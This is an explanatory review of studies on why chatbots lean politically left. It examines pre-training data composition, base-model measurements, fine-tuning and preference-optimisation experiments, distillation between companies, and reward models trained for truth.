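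The researchers drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main collection and 200,000 from most of the others, left out code and mathematics, and removed non-English texts. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the researchers used the left or right label. If one labelled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

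| Collection | Used for | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
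| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection, although at least 93 per cent of each collection is neutral. The post-training sets contain less political text than the pre-training collections, but their political text is much more one-sided.

### How far to trust the ratio

The classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones. On news articles that people had labelled, it found 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. If it missed the same shares in the training data, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be 0.75 / 0.59 = 1.27 times the measured one. Dolma 3's ratio would rise from 1.77 to 2.25, and the range across all six collections would be about 2.1 to 8.0. On a small set of documents from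 Dolma itself, the two rates were closer, at 81 and 89 per cent, which would raise Dolma 3's ratio only to 1.94.

Neutral documents that the classifier mistook for political ones could matter more, because Dolma 3 contains so many neutral documents. Suppose the classifier wrongly labelled just 1 per cent of them as political. Before any correction for missed documents, the true left-to-right ratio would be about 1.3 if it labelled them all left-leaning and about 3.1 if it labelled them all right-leaning.

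The human labels for the Dolma documents also suggest a smaller imbalance. Of 145 documents with a consistent side, 81 were left-leaning and 64 right-leaning, a ratio of 1.27. With so few documents, the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.9 and 1.8. Ceron and colleagues picked these documents for their closeness to particular policy issues, so they aren't a random sample of political text.

As another check, the researchers looked up which news outlets the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 per cent of the documents from outlets with a known leaning. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list, or 79 per cent, counted as left-leaning, and an outlet counted as left-leaning if it had even slightly more left-leaning than right-leaning articles. The check supports the direction of the imbalance but gives little evidence of its size.

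### From documents to positions

A count of left-leaning documents doesn't show what they argue for. Ceron and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether the political documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. With S supporting and O opposing documents,

stance of the text = (S − O) / (S + O).

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. The table shows the stances of two collections, calculated from the published counts.

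| Policy | Side that supports it | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Left | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | Left | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | Left | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | -0.09 | -0.07 |
| Law and order | Right | -0.13 | -0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy | Right | -0.41 | -0.47 |
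| Liberal economic policy | Right | -0.49 | -0.47 |

The two collections lean left on all eight policies, by nearly the same amount on each. The average correlation among the four pre-training collections is 0.96. This is good evidence that different groups end up with politically similar text, whatever filters and sources they use.

For the models, the researchers reused the European voting advice statements and the repeated sampling from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a policy is

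stance of the model = average of a × r over the relevant statements,

where r is the model's response to a statement, from -1 (disagree) to +1 (agree), and a is +1 if agreeing means supporting the policy and -1 if it means opposing it.

Models' stances correlate with those in their training text at 0.88 on average. Five of the seven pairings in that average involve OLMo 3 at different stages of training, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation is 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, though the Pythia result is not statistically significant. Averaging within each model family first, then across the three families, would give 0.82.

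### Does the match go issue by issue?

The correlation of 0.88 is weak evidence that the issue profiles of text and model match closely, because a shared left-wing lean alone would produce a high correlation. Four of the eight policies are left-wing and four are right-wing, so any text and any model that both lean left will tend to support the first four and oppose the rest. A model with exactly the same mild left-wing position on every issue would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly more than Falcon 2 does.

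Reversing the sign on the four right-wing policies makes every positive number mean "left", and the correlation then depends only on where the lean is stronger or weaker. RefinedWeb and The Pile still correlate at 0.98 after this change, so the text collections share an issue profile. Testing whether the models share it too would require the same calculation with their stances. One sign that they might is that most of the models had their weakest stance on law and order, where the text also leans only weakly.

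Even a high correlation after that change would not establish the cause. The collections are so alike that OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon 2's training text almost as well as its own. Eight issues are also too few for a precise estimate, and Falcon 2's correlation has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98.

The measurements also have weaknesses. The statements come from European elections, while the classifier's instructions defined left and right by American terms such as "estate tax" and "death tax". Language models labelled the text, and GPT-5.4 mini was right about 78 per cent of the time when it assigned a stance, but only 69 per cent of the time on law and order. If it shares the political leaning of the models being tested, its mistakes could make the text's leaning look closer to theirs than it is.

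### Base models near the centre

If the lean came from pre-training text, it should be visible before any post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model leaned the same way as the finished assistant on all eight issues, but its stances were weak and two were not statistically significant. Pythia had no significant stance on four issues and slightly favoured restrictive migration policy.

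In a 2024 study, Rozado gave his 11 political tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Their scores were close to the centre and mostly indistinguishable from random answers, which seems to contradict the idea that training data gives chatbots a shared political lean. But Rozado called the result inconclusive because 42 per cent of the replies were invalid and, when he checked a sample of the automatic labels, he agreed with only 56 per cent of them, compared with 93 per cent for the chat models.

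Both findings could be correct. Suppose a base model would score -4 on an economic scale if it responded to the content of every statement, but only one in five of its answers depends on the content and the rest are random, averaging zero. Its expected score would then be -0.8. A lean that small could easily go unnoticed in ten runs of a noisy test but show up in thousands of answers per statement. So a lean in the pre-training text might become visible only after fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. Rozado raised this possibility but could not test it.

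Newer studies also place base models near the centre. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that base models have overall bias scores around zero and move clearly to the left after instruction tuning (further training on instructions and answers). *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three models with respondents to a large American election survey. The base versions were mostly near people who favoured neither party, while all three tuned versions were near strong Democrats. The paper concludes that the partisan lean comes from instruction tuning, not pre-training.

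These three base models mostly gave the same answer when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so their answers weren't just random. But a model can give consistent answers that don't depend on what the question asks. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), OLMo's base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements, answering "no" every time would place it exactly in the centre.

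Base models are better at predicting text than at answering questions, and Lerner and Yvon (2026) used this in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*. They measured how well five base models and their tuned versions predicted party manifestos and parliamentary speeches. For a text t of L tokens, to which the model assigns probability P(t),

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P(t)).

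A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The perplexities of the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.99 across political groups, which Lerner and Yvon take as evidence that political unfairness comes from pre-training.

The ranking of the parties doesn't fit a simple lean to the left, though. On a scale from 0 (hardest to predict) to 4 (easiest), averaged over ten languages, social democrats scored 3.0 to 3.3 across the base models and conservatives 2.4 to 2.6. Parties further left scored about 2, liberals slightly less, and nationalists 0.4 to 0.7. The models seem best at predicting the language of large mainstream parties. Predicting a speech is also different from agreeing with it. Tuning made some models worse at predicting party texts overall but hardly changed which parties they predicted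 best. In the survey studies, however, it changed the models' answers a great deal.

Base models have absorbed political patterns from their training text, but the evidence that they already take left-wing positions is weak and depends on the method. The distinction between base and fine-tuned models is also blurry. OLMo 2's pre-training data, for example, included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, so part of its pre-training may resemble fine-tuning.

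### Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) offer a better test of whether a model's answers match its training text on individual issues. They used 32 cases before the US Supreme Court, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case, so the researchers could also compare the model's answers with public opinion.

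The researchers asked eight models about every case 30 times and recorded how often each one sided with the Court. They also searched five large text collections for keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection", and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly the documents supported the decision. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of human annotators.

The researchers had the exact pre-training collection, an earlier version of Dolma, for only two models, both versions of OLMo. The models' answers correlated with that collection at 0.57 and 0.63, so the text accounts for roughly a third to two fifths of the variation between cases. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with those of the public as a whole, Democrats, or Republicans. A general lean to the left can't easily explain why the models resembled the text, because it would have made them resemble Democrats too.

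Llama 3 70B was the exception among the larger models. Its answers correlated at 0.53 with a collection similar to its training data and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's answers matched three of the collections significantly better than they matched any of the human groups. OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data, so this result is consistent with the company having used similar text but doesn't prove it. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not match the collections significantly, perhaps because much of its training text was in other languages.

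Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data. This is weak evidence that post-training has no influence, because only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning set and only ten had any in the preference set. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so even a link as strong as the one with Dolma could have gone undetected. Fine-tuning on documents that mention no court cases could also change a model's politics, for instance by teaching it a general manner of answering.

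### Training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of training data by changing it, rather than relying on correlations. They continued pre-training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. The six sets were about the same size, and the researchers had filtered out hate speech. They then placed each model on the Political Compass.

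Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text to the right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which moved from 2.97 (authoritarian) to -3.03 (libertarian) after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. Training on news moved RoBERTa by an average of 0.64 points on the social axis and 0.61 on the economic axis. More text and more rounds of training did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

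The experiment that gave RoBERTa a few extra rounds of training on partisan text shows that pre-training text can cause a political shift. Studies of existing models cannot show this. The effects may not carry over to current chatbots, because RoBERTa fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation, and because adding partisan text later differs from training a model on a mixed collection from the start.

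Feng and colleagues also placed 14 existing models, which fell across all four quadrants. The BERT family, which includes RoBERTa, was more authoritarian than the GPT family. The researchers suggest that the BERT models had learned more from older books and the GPT models more from the web. If so, early models differed because their training text differed, and later ones may have become more alike as web text came to dominate.

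### Could new data explain drift?

Later versions usually learn from more recent text, so changes in what people write could move a model between releases. Feng and colleagues tested this by splitting their partisan training text into material from before and after Donald Trump's first inauguration on 20 January 2017. In most cases, models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. However, greater polarisation in newer text would not explain why some later OpenAI models were more moderate than earlier ones.

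The change would also have to be large. Suppose a developer adds new text to its old collection until the new text makes up a fifth of the total. If the old text has a stance of 0.36 on the welfare state and the new text is perfectly balanced, the overall stance falls only to 0.29. The developer could change the stance faster by filtering the old text differently or giving some sources more weight.

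OLMo is one of the few models whose training data outsiders can compare across versions. In the samples from Ceron and colleagues, the main collection had 2.75 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one for OLMo 2 and 1.77 for OLMo 3. In the supervised fine-tuning data, the ratio fell from 11.8 to 6.28. The counts for the two versions may come from different classifiers, so the real change could be smaller. The two models' stances still followed very similar patterns, which suggests that a considerable change in the balance of documents needn't change which side a model takes.

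Some recorded changes are too sudden to come from new pre-training data. When Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores for five days in September 2026, or ChatGPT briefly refused more text about abortion medication, the companies were very unlikely to have collected new text and pre-trained a new model in the meantime. Different pre-training data is a more plausible cause of differences between model generations, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. But companies usually change their post-training as well, and experiments suggest that fine-tuning sets a model's expressed values early. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to give an old and a new base model the same post-training and ask both the same questions.

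## Experiments and arguments on post-training as a shared cause

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested the influence of post-training by post-training base models in different ways and comparing the results. They used four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with three to eight billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither has a political purpose.

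### Fine-tuning sets a stance early

The researchers saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. Each copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent. For each stance on a topic,

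drift magnitude = average probability after training − average probability before training.

After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration had risen by 0.38. That probability neared its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. After training on Alpaca, the same base model's probability of a neutral answer had barely risen (+0.01), but its probability of an answer supporting immigration had risen by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. Of the examples on similar subjects, 72.3 per cent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

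Alpaca's effect may have little to do with politics. Its answers are supportive across topics, and Bhatia and colleagues note that generated training data is often too agreeable. On immigration, abortion and climate action, support is also the left's position, so a model that learned to be positive about everything it was asked would look left-wing on these topics.

### Why preference data often changes little

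After fine-tuning, the researchers applied preference optimisation with two widely used datasets and three algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO. DPO shows most clearly how the data could affect a model's politics. For each prompt, it takes a preferred and a rejected answer and minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (g_preferred − g_rejected)),

where g is the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to write an answer than the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If one answer supports immigration and the other opposes it, this changes the model's stance. If both support it and one is just better written, the model mainly learns to write better.

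Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in the two datasets were of the latter kind and concluded that preference optimisation rarely changes the values a model learned in fine-tuning. The table shows how the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
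| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Not all of these changes are negligible, since SimPO shifts positions on immigration slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca does. All nine changes also go in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the three algorithms used the same data. Common preference datasets could therefore contribute to a shared lean, even if fine-tuning contributes more.

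The researchers then generated preference pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When DPO rewarded the supportive answers, the probability of support for immigration rose by 0.53. When it rewarded the opposing answers, the model moved only partway towards opposing it. PPO hardly changed the stance because its formula penalises moving away from the fine-tuned model. SimPO raised support by 0.15.

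Commercial developers keep their preference data secret, and it may contain clearer political contrasts than the public datasets. For example, a company that tells raters to reject answers with a political opinion creates the kind of contrast that can change a model. The finding about fine-tuning may still apply to some commercial models. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues reporting that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

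### Learning from other companies' models

OpenAI models wrote the answers in both WildChat and Alpaca, so a developer that uses either dataset teaches its own model to answer somewhat like OpenAI's. This could make models from different companies more alike even if no company chose a political position. However, WildChat and Alpaca moved the same base model in different directions, so copying OpenAI doesn't lead to a single placement. The placement depends on which OpenAI model wrote the answers and what it was asked.

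Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and some evidence suggests they also distill competitors' models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

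Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to Techlusive's *Elon Musk reveals xAI relied on OpenAI models “partly” to train Grok* (2026). LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training* reports that he first described this as a general practice among AI companies.

Political positions may have passed from one company's models to another's in this way, but this is conjecture. Most of the alleged copying concerned technical skills. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1 per cent of the total, and mostly sought examples of reasoning, while Moonshot AI and MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. But VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs'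 Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* reports that DeepSeek's queries also concerned getting around censorship, so some of the material may have been political.

Grok and DeepSeek also show the limits of copying as an explanation. Grok had the least typical issue profile of the six models in the Swedish test, although xAI had used OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's profile there was close to Claude's and Gemini's, but it follows the Chinese government's line on Chinese issues. A company could copy another model's general manner and then change its answers on particular topics, which would fit both cases. Copying also can't explain where the lean originated, since the model that others copied must have acquired it some other way.

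Researchers could test this more directly by fine-tuning three copies of the same base model, one each on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini to the same non-political prompts. They could then compare each copy's positions on political issues with those of the model that supplied its training answers.

### Training on generated text again and again

Models can also learn from one another indirectly, because people publish chatbot answers on the web and developers collect web text for pre-training. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with tweets by US senators. The researchers trained a small base model on the tweets and put the new tweets it generated into a pool with further human tweets. They then trained a fresh base model on a sample of the pool, added its tweets, and repeated this for several generations. They started from five mixtures,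 with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent left-wing tweets, and used Llama 3.3 70B to assess the political lean of the generated tweets.

Neutral tweets gradually replaced strongly partisan ones, while the share of mildly partisan tweets stayed about the same. Strong average leans to either side weakened, moderate average leans to the left grew stronger, and moderate average leans to the right became leans to the left.

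All three effects would occur if every chain moved towards the same point slightly left of centre. In an invented example, this point is -0.2 on a scale from -1 (left) to +1 (right), and repeated training takes each chain 60 per cent of the way there.

| Lean at the start | Lean at the end | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| -1.0 | -0.52 | Weaker |
| -0.1 | -0.16 | Stronger |
| +0.1 | -0.08 | Reversed |
| +1.0 | +0.28 | Weaker |

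The starting points are 2.0 apart, and the end points are only 0.8 apart. If something similar happened on the web, models would grow closer together and end up slightly left of centre, but less partisan than much of the human text.

The evidence for this is still limited. The base models had only one to two billion parameters and received no preference optimisation, and nobody filtered out bad tweets as a developer would. Only one language model rated political lean. If it rated neutral text as slightly left-wing, a drift towards neutrality would look like a drift to the left.

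### Whose opinions human feedback rewards

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with those of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. Because of this study, many later papers attribute chatbots' political lean to training on human feedback. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, for example, cites it when calling such training the likely mechanism.

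The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer option and compared these with the shares of a group's members who had chosen it. The similarity between a model and a group is

A = average of 1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and W is the distance between the two sets of answers. W counts how much probability would have to move, and by how many options, to turn one set into the other. Moving from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" therefore costs less than moving to "not at all". A value of 1 means a perfect match. The last column of the table subtracts the conservatives' score from the liberals' score.

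| Model | Type | Conservatives | Liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | Base | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Tuned | 0.748 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Tuned | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Base | 0.800 | 0.786 | -0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Tuned | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpenAI's tuned models, but not AI21's, as shifting markedly towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table suggests a smaller contrast between the two companies. The difference moved 0.022 towards liberals from j1-grande to AI21's tuned model, slightly more than the 0.018 from davinci to text-davinci-002. But AI21 disclosed little about its models, so j1-grande may not be a pure base model. OpenAI's small ada model hardly shifted after tuning.

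Tuning also made text-davinci-003 less similar to liberals, from 0.774 to 0.721, and even less similar to conservatives. On most questions, the tuned model gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to a single option, whereas members of any real group disagree with one another. For instance, it assigned more than 99 per cent to approval of Joe Biden, making its answers more uniform than those of actual Democrats.

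A problem with the measure is that it depends on how evenly a model spreads its answers as well as on what it prefers. A base model that doesn't understand a question might give each of four options a probability of 25 per cent. If one group chose the options 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent of the time, and another chose them 10, 15, 25 and 50 per cent of the time, the model's similarity would be 0.95 to the first group and 0.78 to the second, although it has no opinion.

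*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that such results mostly reflect which groups' answers happen to be spread evenly across the options. It also found that models' responses depended mainly on the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with the options reordered, but reordering can't correct for answers that are close to random. The objection seems strongest for base models, which appeared most similar to moderates and people on low incomes. It can't easily explain the liberal lean of text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on one option per question.

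The link to the raters is also indirect. In a paper on an earlier model, OpenAI reported that its raters were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. These groups roughly match those that OpenAI's tuned models resembled, but Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the raters or data for its commercial models. The models also didn't adopt one group's opinions on everything, since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion.

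If several companies hired raters with similar backgrounds, their models could drift in the same direction. To test this, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one on the preferences of liberal raters and one on those of conservative raters, with identical prompts and guidelines.

### Tuning that teaches neutrality

Post-training also changes whether a model's output takes a side. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of 84 sentences to continue. The base model's output argued for one side or the other depending on the sentence, calling abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The tuned version's output described several viewpoints on the same subjects.

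Tam also measured how strongly each prompt activated a pattern inside the model that distinguishes Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. After tuning, the standard deviation of these scores across prompts fell from 0.235 to 0.07. She had found the pattern in the tuned version, so the base model's scores aren't a reliable measure of its partisanship. The smaller spread is still consistent with what the two versions wrote.

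She suggests that forced choice may have produced the left lean in other studies. Forced choice can't be the whole explanation, because Westwood and colleagues' raters also saw a Democratic slant in free-text answers from most companies' models.

Post-training may also teach models which answers people find acceptable. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research on racial and other social bias in which preference optimisation reduced openly biased answers but not indirect bias. Political questionnaires measure openly stated opinions, so their results could reflect the same effect. Companies that train their models to treat similar answers as acceptable would then get similar scores, even if the models had otherwise learned different things.

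### Does training for truth produce a left lean?

Developers often train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models prefer one political side. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics, in a similar style and length. The bias of a reward model is

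(average score of left-wing statements − average score of right-wing statements) / standard deviation.

Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all scored the left-wing statements higher, and the larger models did so more strongly. These preferences reflect several aims, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truth, so the researchers tried to isolate truth by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They paired each of three sizes of Pythia base model with each of four sets of facts, which ranged from everyday knowledge to school science. Eleven of the 12 combinations leaned left, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models.

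Political facts in the training data can't explain much of the lean. Only about 2 per cent of the examples in one dataset and less than 1 per cent in the others concerned politics, and the researchers removed them. They also checked whether false statements and right-wing ones shared superficial features, such as more negations. A simple model that used only three-word sequences reproduced the lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets.

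The lean varies widely by topic. The table combines the published estimates of the general lean and of each topic's departure from it. Negative numbers mean the reward models preferred left-wing statements. The two columns use different scales.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | -1.37 | -0.07 |
| Labour unions | -0.67 | -0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | -0.54 | -0.12 |
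| Death penalty | -0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The models trained on truth leaned left more than three times as far on labour unions, where people disagree largely about interests and values, as on climate change, where one side more often rejects the scientific consensus. They also preferred right-wing statements on the death penalty. If the models had learned that left-wing positions are more often true, we would expect a strong left lean on climate change. This pattern looks more like an association left over from pre-training than a consequence of truthfulness.

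Fulay and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of the left lean, and they acknowledge that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for the left because it leans left. Reversing the labels to reward false statements would be a useful control. If truth caused the lean, the models trained this way should prefer the right. If they still preferred the left, the cause would have to be something both sets of models share, such as the base model or the test statements.

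### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers can't avoid the lean without giving up their own aims. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest.
2. In practice, a harmless model avoids discrimination and other harm, and an honest one follows the best evidence and expert consensus.
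3. The left gives these values more weight, while developers' guidelines omit others that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
4. A model that is harmless and honest must therefore lean left.

He concludes that researchers who call the lean a problem are in effect arguing against making AI harmless and honest. He supports the third premise with studies that associate liberals with openness and reflective thinking, and left-led governments with less inequality and better public health. He also cites Fulay and colleagues' result as evidence that greater truthfulness increases the lean.

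The third premise doesn't establish the conclusion. Conservatives also want to avoid harm and unfairness, but they often disagree with the left about what causes them. Opponents of abortion see it as a serious harm, and supporters of long prison sentences want to protect future victims. A developer's instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle either issue. Someone has to decide which harms count, and that decision could produce a political lean even though the aim isn't partisan.

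The argument about honesty is stronger where one party rejects an established fact more often than the other, as with climate change in the United States. But few questions on political tests are about such facts. Facts alone don't determine how high taxes should be or how many immigrants a country should admit.

If harmlessness and honesty caused the whole lean, it should be weaker on economic questions than on social ones. But Löhr and colleagues found that their models' economic scores were generally further from the centre than their social scores. Hagendorff could reply that inequality is harmful and that redistribution reduces it. But that reply assumes redistribution does more good than harm, which is one of the main disagreements between left and right.

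Hagendorff's claim that training models to avoid harm and falsehoods inevitably produces a political slant also seems too strong. Google trains its models this way, yet Americans who rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers saw almost no slant. To defend his claim, Hagendorff would have to show that Gemini is balanced only because it is less honest, for example because it treats fringe claims as equal to established facts. That is possible, but a model can present two views on the minimum wage without saying anything false.

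Grok is a less convincing counterexample to Hagendorff's argument. xAI moved it to the right on some topics, but Hagendorff could reply that it also became less harmless, since it made antisemitic posts in July 2025. xAI mainly blamed those posts on instructions in the system prompt, so they don't show that conservative positions and harmful behaviour have to go together.

A weaker version of the argument is plausible. Developers with similar aims may write similar guidelines, and staff or raters may apply them in ways that favour the left. This would help explain why chatbots from companies that don't share data have similar political placements. It would also mean that a company could change its chatbot's placement by applying the same aims differently.

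### How little training can change a model

Researchers have changed models' political behaviour with little training. Rozado moved models along the political spectrum with light fine-tuning. Phan and colleagues developed consistency training to make models treat political sides equally. They used about 500 prompts to teach Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, to describe both sides in a balanced way, and about 500 to make it more helpful.

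For balance, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. It then scored Qwen's answers from 1 to 5 by where they fell between the two, with 3 as the midpoint. The reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness,

so a refusal earned nothing, however neutral it was. Adding the two numbers would have allowed the model to collect points for balance by saying very little. The other 500 prompts rewarded helpfulness alone.

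| Score (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9 | 61.5 |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6 | 95.1 |
| Average of the two | 36.3 | 78.3 |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82 | 98 |

The last row is the best evidence that the training did more than teach Qwen to satisfy its judge, because Anthropic's prompts differ considerably from those used in training. Phan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 calculate the first three rows so that Gemini didn't grade the model it had trained. The result still depends on where Gemini places the midpoint, which could lean to one side.

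These scores don't show that Qwen moved towards the political centre. The researchers write that the training made Qwen more centrist on a separate test of policy preferences, but they also say it stayed within the same range as before. Qwen may therefore have become much more even-handed while its placement barely changed. Rozado's fine-tuning and the DPO experiment with opposing answers are better evidence that placement is easy to change.

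The similarity between companies' models is harder to explain if ordinary fine-tuning can shift a political stance within the first tenth of training, because every company then has many opportunities to move its model away from the others, even by accident. If a political lean were very difficult to remove, models could stay close together just because they had all learned from similar web text.

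Chance alone is unlikely to produce the observed pattern. Democrats who rated free-text answers saw a left slant in the models of seven out of eight companies. If each company's post-training were equally likely to push its model left or right, at least seven of the eight would lean left only 3.5 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the companies are independent, but shared data, similar guidelines and copying would undermine that assumption.

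Companies may also have little reason to change a model's political lean, even though they can. A developer that wants a better coding assistant won't pay for political training unless customers, regulators or its owners ask for it. The model then keeps whatever lean its general training data gave it. This is compatible with targeted changes such as xAI's, which show what a company can do when it wants a different result.

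If companies copy OpenAI's models by regularly training on their outputs, a change in how OpenAI's models answer political questions should appear in other companies' models some months later, once they have trained on the newer answers. Similar guidelines or raters would not produce this delay. Checking for the delay would require repeated tests of several companies' models and a record of when each company collected its training data.
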